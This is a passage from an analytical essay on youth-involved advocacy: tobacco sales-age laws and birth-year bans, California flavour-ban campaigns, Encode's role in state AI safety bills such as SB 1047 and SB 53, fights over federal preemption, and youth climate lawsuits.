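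In March 2015 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, had published much stronger support for the policy, predicting that a national minimum sales age of 21 would eventually cut the number of people who start smoking at 15 to 17 by 25%. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Tobacco 21 Laws to Reduce Underage Access* credits this report with speeding up adoption, which reached more than 500 localities and 19 states by the end of 2019. In Washington State, one national health charity declined to support the first year's bill for lack of evidence, but made the policy one of its top priorities after the report.

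Hudson, Kurti and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of Tobacco 21*, interviewed 78 people about how ten states passed their laws. Legislators led the effort in all ten, and doctors joined them in three. In Massachusetts, more than 230 towns and cities acted before the state did. One campaigner there thought legislators cared more about the number of towns than their populations, so the campaign pursued even the smallest towns.

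Young people took part mainly as witnesses, trained by advocacy organisations. Some interviewees called the students' testimony pivotal, because they could describe things legislators had not seen, such as school toilets closed because so many people vaped in them. But 53 of the 78 interviewees were advocates, and all ten states had passed the law, so the interviews can't rule out that students testified just as well in states where the bill failed.

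The rise in teenage vaping probably did more to get these laws passed than any witness's testimony. In November 2018 a national survey showed that e-cigarette use among high-school students had risen by about three-quarters in a year, and several states passed their laws within months. Congress raised the national minimum sales age to 21 on 20 December 2019. Evaluations of the earlier state laws have mostly been favourable. *Beyond Tobacco Prevention* cites an analysis that found significantly less smoking among people aged 18 to 20.

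### How states stop the next town

By 2019 the campaigners had unexpected allies. Altria, the maker of Marlboro, had decided in 2018 to stop opposing a minimum sales age of 21, and JUUL was lobbying for it. The bills these companies supported often included preemption, a rule that bars lower levels of government from making their own laws on a subject.

A state can preempt local laws with one sentence in a long bill. JUUL lobbied for an Arkansas law that raised the tobacco sales age to 21 and stopped local governments from making any rules on the sale or distribution of tobacco, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Hidden Agenda* (2024). Arkansas teenagers could then no longer win a ban on sweet-flavoured e-cigarettes from their town council. Five of the ten states that Hudson and colleagues studied ended up with some form of preemption. Preemption lets companies deal with one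 legislature instead of hundreds of towns, and it stops towns from setting new precedents. Some members of Congress have since tried to preempt state AI laws in the same way.

Retailers have a reasonable argument for preemption, since a chain with shops in many towns has to train its staff in different rules for each. Jon Hurst, who leads the Massachusetts retailers' association, complained of the prospect of "351 different rules". Campaigners for a state law in Hawaii used a similar argument. Differing local rules create pressure for a single rule, which can either match the strictest town's or forbid towns from setting strict rules.

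Health groups disagreed over whether to accept a higher age on these terms. In Texas, one organisation left the coalition when preemption was added to the bill. In Virginia, the industry promoted the bill at the end of the session. A health official told campaigners that it was certain to pass and advised them to concentrate on removing its exemption for soldiers, but they fought the whole bill and lost. California's groups were ready to withdraw their support for the state's 2016 age-21 bill if preemption was added, and cities there remained free to regulate flavoured tobacco. A group that decides before negotiations start what it will not accept can at least threaten to withdraw its support.

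### Banning sales by year of birth

In 2020 Brookline adopted a stricter rule, this time proposed by two adults, the pharmacist Anthony Ishak and the law professor Katharine Silbaugh. It barred shops from ever selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2000. Unlike an age limit, the ban continues to apply as people get older, so the share of adults who can buy tobacco shrinks every year. Anyone who could already buy it legally kept that right. The Town Meeting passed the rule by 139 votes to 78, a far closer result than the vote on the students' proposal in 2012.

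Silbaugh said in BU Today's *Can Brookline's New Anti-Smoking Law Create a Tobacco-Free Generation?* that the idea came from an older academic paper. Balanga City in the Philippines passed a similar ban in 2016, before Brookline did, according to The Nation's Health.

Brookline's retailers also sued, arguing that the state's age-21 law preempted the ban because it overrode any "inconsistent, contrary or conflicting" local law on the minimum age. The state attorney general had already concluded that this provision applied only to towns that wanted to allow sales to people under 21. Northeastern Law Magazine's *PHAI Argues for Brookline Tobacco Ban at SJC* explains that Brookline's lawyers also relied on wording in the state law that let towns limit or prohibit tobacco purchases. The state's highest court upheld the ban in March 2024. Campaigners who fail to keep preemption out of a bill should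 therefore still argue over the bill's wording, because it can determine what towns may do years later.

Other towns had been waiting for the ruling, and the first acted that same month. By April 2026, 22 Massachusetts towns with a combined population of more than 600,000 had such bans, according to The Examination's *The Massachusetts activist fighting to ban nicotine for generations to come* (2026). Eight volunteers, including a retired doctor and Maureen Buzby, a 78-year-old tobacco inspector, had done much of the lobbying. They have lost in several towns, including Barnstable, and a statewide bill may take several more years.

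New Zealand officials consulted Brookline officials before announcing a national version of the town's law in 2021. Parliament passed it the next year, banning tobacco sales to people born after 2008, but a new government repealed it in February 2024, as The Nation's Health reported. The sales ban would not have started until 2027. A long delay can make a law easier to pass, but it also gives opponents time to win an election before people are used to the law.

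The British version survived a change of government because both main parties wanted it. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government introduced a bill that lapsed when he called the 2024 election, and Labour then introduced its own. Labour's bill became law in April 2026 (Partridge, 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*). From 1 January 2027, no shop in the United Kingdom may sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, and no adult may buy it for them (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026, *Selling tobacco, herbal smoking products and cigarette papers*). The oldest people affected turn 18 that day. The birth-year rule does not cover vapes.

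Brookline deserves at most a little credit for the British law, because New Zealand's plan was the better-known model and an official review in 2022 had recommended a steadily rising age limit for England.

Birth-year bans fall entirely on people who are young or not yet born when adults vote for them. Peter Brennan, who runs a New England convenience-store association, says the bans violate the civil liberties of adults. The teenagers affected will soon be adults, so a youth group that supports such a ban should find out whether other young people agree. *Should the Legal Age for Tobacco Be Raised?* (Kowitt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2017) found that 76.4% of Americans aged 13 to 17 who were asked about an age limit of 21 supported it. Waiting until 21 is a much smaller restriction than never being allowed to buy tobacco, so this finding doesn't settle whether young people support birth-year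 bans.

### Thirty-six campaigns in California

The histories of Needham and Brookline leave out most of the towns where campaigners failed. California's records are more complete. From 2017 to 2021 the state paid 36 local health programmes, nearly all of them covering a whole county, to campaign for bans on flavoured tobacco. Hellesen, Haun and Dove read the final report from each programme for *Facilitators and Barriers to Passing Local Policies* (2024) and found that 19 had succeeded and 17 had not.

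Hellesen and colleagues list the involvement of young people among the things that helped. That is easy to believe, and one successful campaign trained 87 young volunteers, who hung leaflets on front doors and wrote for the newspapers. But they also give details for every campaign, and counting these gives a different impression:

| | Successful campaigns (19) | Unsuccessful campaigns (17) |
|---|---|---|
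| Involved young people | 18 | 16 |
| Involved or broadened a local coalition | 17 | 11 |
| Shared survey results or other data | 15 | 10 |
| Recruited a champion, such as a council member | 11 | 5 |
| Were in an urban area | 16 | 2 |

Young people took part in about 95% of the successful campaigns and 94% of the unsuccessful ones. These rates are too similar to show that youth participation helped or hurt a campaign's chances, though looking at only the successes or only the failures could suggest that it did.

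Only two campaigns did not involve young people, far too few to show whether young people usually help. One of the two succeeded, in Modoc County, which has fewer than 9,000 people, so young people were not essential. "Involved" is also a broad description that could cover both the 87 volunteers and a couple of teenagers at one meeting. If young people help only when they do a lot, a yes-or-no measure would hide their effect.

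Location predicts success much better, since 16 of 18 urban campaigns succeeded and only 3 of 18 rural ones did. But location alone doesn't explain the difference. Reports from rural counties described conservative officials who disliked restricting local businesses, and some of these counties had no major news outlet. Earlier policy may matter as much. Campaigns succeeded in all 11 places that the American Lung Association graded C or better for their tobacco rules, compared with 2 of the 15 graded F. The grades date from 2019, so a few may already reflect the new bans.

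Part of the gap may arise because the evaluation counted a programme as successful if it won just one policy. Los Angeles County has 88 cities with their own councils and Alpine County has none, so campaigners in Los Angeles had many more chances to win one.

The other rows of the table should also be read with care. Programmes reported a champion in 58% of successes and 29% of failures, but the champions may not explain the difference, because a council member is more likely to champion a ban that colleagues already like. The programmes also wrote these reports themselves, and a blank can mean either that a programme had no champion or that it didn't mention one.

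A group deciding where to start can still use the location figures to predict which council will agree, even without knowing why. But the places where a rule is easiest to pass may need it least. About 5% of adults smoked in Santa Clara County, which passed a ban, compared with 17.5% in Yuba County, which did not.

California's legislature banned most flavoured tobacco sales in August 2020, while the local campaigns were still running. Tobacco companies spent $21 million gathering signatures for a referendum. This delayed the law by 22 months, but voters kept it.

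### Testing shops, and testing chatbots

The young people in these campaigns mostly worked on purchase surveys. Someone who is, or looks, under the legal age goes into each shop on a list and tries to buy tobacco, usually while an adult waits outside. The team records whether the clerk asked for identification and agreed to the sale. A council can then compare the percentage of shops that agreed to sell with the figures for other towns, or for the same shops a year later. Adults can organise the survey, but they can't easily replace the buyer, because selling tobacco to adults is legal.

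Since the 1990s, federal law has required every state to run random inspections of this kind and to keep illegal sales low or risk losing funding for addiction treatment. Local surveys are instead meant to show officials that they have a problem.

Fifteen of the Californian programmes reported results, and the share of shops that sold illegally ranged from none to 57%. Campaigns that found a high rate had a strong argument for a new law. In one rural county, only 2 of 34 shops sold to the young buyers, and officials concluded that they did not need one. Because a survey could also weaken a campaign's case, the high rates found elsewhere are more believable.

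Test buying is real work, but it gives young buyers little say unless they also help decide which shops to test and what to ask the council for. They should do it only with the authorities' agreement, because some states, including Utah and Virginia, passed age-21 laws that penalise the young buyer.

The closest equivalent for AI is to open a chatbot account as a 14-year-old, ask a fixed list of questions about subjects such as self-harm or extreme dieting, and record the replies. This is harder to score than a cigarette sale, because people will disagree about which replies are harmful, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next day. Testers would need to write their scoring rules first, ask each question many times, and publish the number of harmful replies out of the total instead of the worst reply. Teenagers also have less of an advantage as testers here, because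 an adult who couldn't pass for 14 in a shop can enter a false birthday online. They may be most useful in writing the questions, since they know what people their age ask chatbots.

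## Negotiating a bill: youth-founded groups and AI law

In most American states, legislators and lobbyists rewrite a bill without the people who campaign for it. California lets some campaigners take part, and Encode has twice used that access to work on rules for frontier AI developers. Sneha Revanur founded the group in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with computerised estimates of which defendants were risky to release. Voters rejected the measure, though bail companies had also spent heavily against it.

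Revanur worried at first that officials would trust AI systems that did not work well. She changed her mind when ChatGPT came out during her first year at university, and now worries more that society is unprepared for very capable systems. Encode's 2024 agenda, written by activists aged 22 and under, still covered both concerns among its nearly two dozen demands, which ranged from labels on AI-generated political advertisements to a treaty on autonomous weapons. The group has since replaced its volunteer chapters with a small paid staff, so "youth-founded" describes it better than "youth-led".

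A Californian bill must have a legislator as its author, but outside organisations can co-sponsor it. Co-sponsors help draft the text, collect letters of support, testify at hearings and take part in negotiations over amendments. They have no vote, and the author can overrule them. In 2026, Revanur told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that Encode had been present for many of the negotiations on both its AI safety bills, but that much depended on the bills' author, State Senator Scott Wiener.

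### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, summarises SB 1047. Developers of the most powerful models would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and assess its risks before release, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee developers.

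Encode recruited labour unions and Hollywood actors to support the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nancy Pelosi opposed it. Both houses passed it comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security.

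Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. One of the group's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, started small. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the April version protected whistleblowers at AI companies and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. The committee had received no timely opposition, and in May the full Senate passed the bill by 37 votes to 0. That vote is weak evidence of support for the eventual law, because most of the law was not yet in the bill. Wiener added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents only in July, after the experts had finished their report. In a press release, Encode (2025) welcomed the additions and pointed out that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made such commitments voluntarily.

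A week later, an Assembly committee strengthened the bill despite objections from technology companies, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The committee added a yearly independent audit of whether a company was following its own safety plan, which would have started in 2030 to give an auditing profession time to develop.

By September 2025, SB 53 no longer required audits. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* lists 13 sets of changes that legislators had made "to address opposition concerns". The table compares the main terms.

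| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 before the September cuts | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yes | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Company says whether it has it | No duty |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Company explains its decision | Company publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Dangerous use inside the company | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Company publishes its risk assessments | Company sends the state confidential summaries |
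| Developers with the main duties | Those whose model cost over $100 million to train | Those with revenue over $100 million | Those with revenue over $500 million |
| Maximum fine | A share of the cost of training | $10 million | $1 million |

Revanur recalled the audits as "very central to the bill originally". That is true of SB 1047, but SB 53 included them for less than two months.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers of such models must publish a framework explaining how they look for and address catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's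 control. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks can take their concerns to the attorney general, and their employer may not punish them for it.

Under the law, each company writes its own safety framework, and the state can fine it for breaking the framework's rules or lying about them. The law sets no safety standard of its own. In a letter reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors called the duties "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". This was a good argument for passing the bill, but it is also a reason not to expect much from it. The main practical change is probably that a company can no longer drop a promise quietly, because it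 has to publish and justify any important change to its framework within 30 days.

### What Encode won in the negotiations

Revanur's best example of Encode's influence is that SB 53 covers models a company uses internally without releasing them. A company's most capable model is often one the public has never used. She says industry lobbyists wanted to remove this provision, and that it survived mainly because Encode negotiated hard.

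The legislative record supports part of Encode's account. The provision on internal use stayed in the bill when much else was cut, though in a weaker form, since companies now send summaries to an office that must keep them confidential. But SB 1047 had already covered the dangerous use of models as well as their release, and the sponsors wrote in their letter that the requirement to manage risks from internal use mirrors the experts' report. The committee analyses do not record who argued for what in private, so Encode's account of its own role depends on Revanur's word.

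She also overstates the result a little when she says the law created a secure channel for employees to warn the state about internal models. Employees' warnings go to the attorney general, who already ran a whistleblower hotline. The confidential channel to the Office of Emergency Services is for the companies' summaries.

### Why the second bill passed

In an interview with Revanur, Zershaaneh Qureshi raised the possibility that SB 53 was an easy win that needed little help from Encode, because it was much weaker than SB 1047 and new "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3 had alarmed people in the meantime.

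Revanur called these fair criticisms and agreed that SB 53 "wasn't an against-all-odds victory". But she thinks the vetoed bill, SB 1047, made it possible. The campaign for SB 1047 built a coalition and a working relationship with Wiener's office, and made legislators familiar with the idea of regulating frontier AI. It also attracted so much attention that Newsom convened the experts whose report became the basis of SB 53.

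The official analyses confirm the last of these links, tracing SB 53 to the experts' report and the report to Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The sponsors' letter matches SB 53's main provisions to specific recommendations in the report. Without SB 1047 to veto, Newsom would have had much less reason to ask for a report.

But the evidence that weakening the bill mattered is just as good. Legislators recorded what they had cut and why, and several critics changed sides. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm approval after amendments, endorsed SB 53. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047 and later advised the Trump White House on AI, praised the restraint of the new bill's drafters. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but this cannot explain his change of mind, because SB 53 has the same limit and puts its main duties on fewer companies. He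 appears to have wanted a lighter bill, or at least one his own experts approved of.

It is harder to tell how much the new models changed opinion in Sacramento. The committee's staff cited o3 in their July analysis as a sign of rapid progress, but they relied much more on the experts' report.

This evidence does not show how much Encode itself contributed. It was one of three co-sponsors of each bill, and 48 organisations supported SB 53 by September, including the state's labour federation and the University of California. The groundwork argument is therefore better evidence that SB 1047 was worthwhile than that Encode was influential. It also suggests that other campaigners should plan for a second year, because the organisations that lost in 2024 still had their allies and a legislator to author the bill when the experts reported.

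### New York and Illinois

Qureshi also asked whether a weak first law lowers the standard for later laws. New York's experience suggests that it can. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025, when SB 53 still contained no safety plans. The New York bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated for six months and signed it in December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's new law. The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million.

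New York did keep a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

Illinois adopted the kind of audit requirement that California's legislators had removed. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits start in 2028, two years earlier than California's would have. The same few companies operate in both states, so the removal set the campaign back less than it first seemed. California's legislators also returned to the subject in 2026, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection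 analysed a bill on AI auditors and a state standards commission.

OpenAI backed the Illinois bill, including the audits, although it had opposed audits in California. Revanur thinks the company changed its position because its employees had noticed its lobbying and complained, outside pressure had some effect, and fighting every bill had stopped working. She was careful not to credit Encode.

Encode says on its website that it "helped pass" the New York and Illinois laws. The claim is modest and probably true, but there is less on record to check it against because these states, unlike California, do not give outside groups a formal co-sponsor role.

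### The fight over federal preemption

AI companies have asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including those already passed, much as tobacco companies asked states to preempt local tobacco laws. Supporters of federal preemption make the serious argument that the strictest large state in effect sets the rules for the whole country, even though people elsewhere never voted for its legislators. This happens because a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state.

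In 2025, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Encode organised five open letters in a month and a half, representing more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. Samara Gorton, a high-school student and member of Design It For Us, asked readers of *When Big Tech Wins, Kids Lose* to contact their senators. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

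The margin exaggerates how many senators the campaign had persuaded. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, where musicians were worried about AI copies of their voices, had agreed on a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz and then abandoned it. After that the ban was clearly going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Seventeen Republican governors had also opposed the ban, and Republican senators probably listened more to them than to a youth group. When another attempt followed later in the year, 36 attorneys general from both parties objected, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's statement *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*.

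Encode's most plausible contribution was to bring these opponents together. Adam Billen, now its co-executive director, runs monthly calls for hundreds of allies. Revanur admits that uniting people with different aims is easier when they are all against something. The coalition includes conservatives, actors and mothers who blame chatbots for their children's deaths, and it might well split over what a federal law should contain.

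The campaign against preemption has held in Congress but done less well elsewhere. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports the task force's first win, in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state over an AI law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it three days later. Colorado's legislators then advanced a narrower replacement. The state backed down before any full ruling on the law, so the case does not show that California's or New York's laws would be struck down.

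The White House has also published a non-binding framework that proposes overriding state laws that impose "undue burdens", according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *Protecting Kids from GenAI* (2026). By the summer, The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, was attacking efforts by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that it said would weaken state AI laws. Congress had still not overridden those laws in November, when New York was registering developers.

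Revanur wants a federal law that is stronger than the state laws, and thinks the state laws give her side bargaining power. But SB 53 itself contains preemption, since one of the September changes stopped Californian cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Encode therefore accepted in California the kind of restriction it opposes nationally. Few cities were likely to write such rules, so Encode may have given up little, but the concession makes it harder for the group to argue that preemption is wrong in itself.

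### AI and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

Encode also claims credit for a short provision in the annual defence act for 2025, which it describes as the first American law on AI in launching nuclear weapons. In the provision, Congress declared it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

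The demand was narrow enough for Congress to grant in one sentence. It was also easy to accept because the government had already promised, in its 2022 nuclear strategy, to keep a human involved in these decisions. The provision has no penalty and probably changed nothing about how the armed forces operate. It is still valuable because a future administration can rewrite a strategy document by itself but needs Congress to change a statute.

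### OpenAI's subpoena and the election money

While working on SB 53, Encode also became involved in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In early 2025 it filed a brief supporting his objection to the company's plan to become a for-profit business. That summer, as SB 53 neared its final votes, a sheriff's deputy went to the home of Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents.

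Calvin made this public in October, after Newsom signed the bill, in a thread that was viewed about 6 million times. He said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53 and accused it of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that companies normally serve such papers at an organisation's office, and that Encode had feared its conversations with legislators would leak during negotiations.

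OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had inserted itself into the case on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was backing it. He called the subpoena a routine step in litigation and said that deputies often deliver legal papers in their spare time. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested making it consistent with other rules. Revanur agrees that the company had ended its formal opposition, but says it kept lobbying against the bill.

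OpenAI had some reason to ask about money, since one of Encode's funders, the Future of Life Institute, received a large donation from Musk in its early years. But that is not evidence that he directed Encode, and OpenAI also demanded messages about a state bill, which goes well beyond asking who paid for a legal brief. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Revanur later called OpenAI's concern about collusion reasonable, partly because Encode would meet the company's lobbyists again in every state. She says relations have since improved.

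Small groups can expect this kind of pressure once their bills matter, and even lawful pressure is expensive. Before joining a lawsuit, a group could ask a lawyer what it might have to hand over, and assume that an opponent may read its messages.

Companies have also started to spend on elections. The political action committee Leading the Future, whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light national rules and had raised $125 million for the 2026 midterms, according to Qureshi. Its targets included Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

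Revanur dismisses the committees that oppose regulation as a "paper tiger". She argues that money decides elections mainly when the issue is one voters ignore, such as cryptocurrency, and that attacks have made some candidates better known. She may be right about voters, but the money can also influence legislators. A state representative who sees millions of dollars spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor the next bill.

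### Sexual deepfakes

Teenagers have the clearest claim to influence over a different federal law. In October 2023, a classmate of 14-year-old Elliston Berry in Texas used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her and her friends into nude images, and shared them on Snapchat. Her mother spent months trying to get the images removed. Snapchat acted after Senator Cruz's office contacted the company. Francesca Mani, also 14, had a similar experience at her New Jersey school that October and began lobbying for new laws.

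Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2024, and Cruz credits the girls with inspiring it. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent, and platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

The girls had help that few campaigners get, including public support from Melania Trump. Encode says it also helped to pass the law. But Berry and Mani could describe a specific harm and knew what would have stopped it, and almost nobody wanted to defend the other side. Someone worried about losing control of a future AI system has none of these advantages. The law still has critics, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which warns that platforms facing a 48-hour deadline will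 remove lawful material without checking the complaint.

### Design codes for children and the courts

Laws on product design have had much more trouble. In 2022 California passed an Age-Appropriate Design Code, modelled on a British one. It told companies to consider how their products might harm children and to give them strong privacy settings by default. Young activists supported it, but its co-sponsors were two adult-run organisations, Common Sense Media and the 5Rights Foundation. Some of the activists then launched Design It For Us in March 2023. The group describes its leaders as aged 18 to 26. One was Emma Lembke, who had founded the group Log Off, according to The Up and Up's *'This is an attempt to protect the next generation'*.

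NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued before California's law took effect, and a federal judge blocked it in September 2023. NetChoice argued that companies required to judge whether their content might harm children would suppress lawful speech to protect themselves, and that the First Amendment does not let a state require this. An appeals court later narrowed the order, but in March 2025 the judge blocked the whole law again.

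The coalition moved on to other states. In *We're demanding a better online world for everyone*, Design It For Us claims that it "led the successful passage" of design codes in Maryland and Vermont. Campaigners there had learned from California and wrote codes that dealt more with features and data and less with content. NetChoice sued over Maryland's code as well. In 2024, Vermont's governor vetoed a broad privacy bill that contained a code, partly because of the Californian case, and signed a separate code a year later. SB 1047 and SB 53 went through the same sequence of a veto and then a narrower law, so the pattern is not unique to AI safety.

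The word "led" is hard to accept without more evidence, because the adult organisations behind California's code were also working in these states. The coalition also points to the Senate's 91-to-3 vote for the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024. The bill drew attention but did not become law, because the House never voted on it before the session ended.

More recent bills deal with chatbots. In May 2026 a Senate committee advanced the GUARD Act. According to Boies Schiller Flexner, the bill would require age checks and keep AI companies from offering chatbots to children. In June, New York's legislature unanimously passed a bill on chatbot safety for young users.

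In October, a youth-led AI safety group published a platform that combined these concerns with the ones behind SB 53. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) lists the group's main goals as preventing catastrophic risk, letting states pass their own laws, protecting people from digital fakes, and designing products that help and protect people. Four goals are easier to remember than Encode's two dozen, but some are easier to grant than others. Congress could meet the second simply by not blocking state laws, while preventing catastrophic risk still needs a bill.

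### Where young people disagree

Unlike design codes, which regulate what companies build, a ban on social media for under-16s restricts young people themselves. Australia introduced the first national ban in December 2025, and two 15-year-olds challenged it in the country's High Court. The British government announced a ban of its own in June 2026.

Shout Out UK's *Our Response to the Government's Under-16 Social Media Ban* (2026) argued that a ban is not enough without education and action against the technology companies. More than 60,000 people had already answered the government's consultation. According to UK Youth, a charity that helped run the consultation, young people asked for safer platforms and more control, but also for stronger age checks, which any ban would need. Several teenage advisory councils signed ConnectSafely's *Youth Open Letter on Online Safety Policy*, which urges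 governments not to rely on restrictions alone. ConnectSafely has received money from technology companies, so its council may not be typical.

Some young people want more restrictions. *Canadian youth lobby Ottawa for action on AI safety and online harms* (SFU News, 2026) reports that a Canadian youth assembly took proposals to Ottawa in April 2026, including age verification for generative AI platforms. Encode is more cautious about restrictions. When allies ask it to support a child safety bill, Calvin first checks how the bill would affect free speech.

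These groups can work together on design rules and still oppose each other on age limits. An under-16 ban would not apply to any of Design It For Us's leaders, so a coalition like theirs should survey 13- to 15-year-olds before taking a position on such a ban.

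## Going to court: youth climate cases and the World Court opinion

A trade association blocked California's design code by persuading a single judge. Young people have also gone to court, mostly over climate change. Lawsuits are useful to people who cannot vote, because a judge has to rule on a valid claim even if no politician cares about it, and a child can sue through a parent or guardian.

*Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026) counts more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries since 1986. Of the 215 cases against governments since 2015 that reached a country's highest court, more than half had outcomes that favored climate action. Young people's success rate may be lower, because this figure covers claimants of all ages and weak cases often fail in lower courts before reaching the highest one.

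Claimants face four hurdles. They need standing, the right to bring a case, which usually requires a personal injury that the court can remedy. They must show that the defendant has violated a legal right. They must ask for an order that a judge is willing to make, and the government then has to comply with it.

Few of these cases are youth-led. Adult lawyers usually choose the legal argument, and the youngest plaintiff in the best-known American victory was two years old when the case began.

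### Standing in the American federal courts

Twenty-one young Americans sued the federal government in 2015 in Juliana v. United States. They claimed a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life, and asked the court to order the government to draw up a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions.

Federal courts apply three tests for standing: the plaintiff must have a concrete injury, the defendant must have caused it, and a court must be able to remedy it. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted that the plaintiffs had passed the first two tests, at least for that stage of the case. One plaintiff had left her home on the Navajo Reservation because water was scarce, and another had repeatedly fled floods. The government had contributed to these injuries, since about a quarter of the fossil fuels extracted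 in the United States come from federal land and waters, where drilling requires its permission.

The plaintiffs lost on the third test, by two votes to one. Their own experts had said that ending federal support for fossil fuels would not be enough and that the country had to transform its whole energy system. A judge would have had to decide whether the government's plan was good enough and then supervise it for decades. The majority thought only elected politicians could make such choices. The dissenting judge compared the government to one that shuts down its only defences while an asteroid approaches.

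The plaintiffs amended their complaint and continued the case until March 2025, when the Supreme Court refused to hear their last appeal. The Justice Department pointed out that it had defended the case under three administrations, so waiting for a friendlier president would not have helped the plaintiffs.

Our Children's Trust, the law firm behind *Juliana*, then brought a narrower case. In May 2025 it sued on behalf of 22 young people over three of President Trump's executive orders promoting fossil fuels. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of this case too, in *Lighthiser v. Trump* (2026). The orders tell agencies to promote energy production within existing law. The judges thought nobody could tell which later decisions would result from the orders and which the agencies would have made anyway, so the plaintiffs failed on causation as well as remedy. Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden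 had each appointed one of the three judges, according to Inside Climate News' *Appeals Court Affirms Dismissal of Youth Climate Case Against Trump*.

The two cases leave federal plaintiffs in a difficult position. The Juliana plaintiffs could show causation fairly easily because they blamed 50 years of policy, but they needed an enormous remedy. In the other case, which blamed three documents, causation was much harder to show, and the remedy was still too large because it would have covered hundreds of agency decisions. The judges suggested the usual alternative of challenging those decisions one at a time under the laws that govern them. This is slow and gets few headlines, but federal courts do cancel individual permits and rules.

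The appeals court did not decide whether the executive orders were constitutional, and no other court has. Public Justice (2026), which also represented the plaintiffs, still called the ruling the first by a federal appeals court to deny review of an unconstitutional executive order. The full appeals court refused to rehear the case on 10 August 2026. The ruling is not binding precedent, though a similar ruling from April is.

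The April case concerned discounting, which means counting future money as worth less than present money when weighing a rule's costs and benefits. At a rate of 3% a year, $100 of damage in 50 years' time counts as about $23 today. Eighteen minors argued that this discriminates against children. The law professor Adler (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that they failed all three tests. Their objection to discounting is reasonable, and economists have argued about it for decades, but the children could not connect an agency's discounting to damage to their own homes.

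### Montana's constitutional right

At least seven of the 22 Lighthiser plaintiffs had already won a climate case in Montana's state courts. They described much the same harm in both cases, but Montana's constitution guarantees a "clean and healthful environment", a right the federal constitution does not contain.

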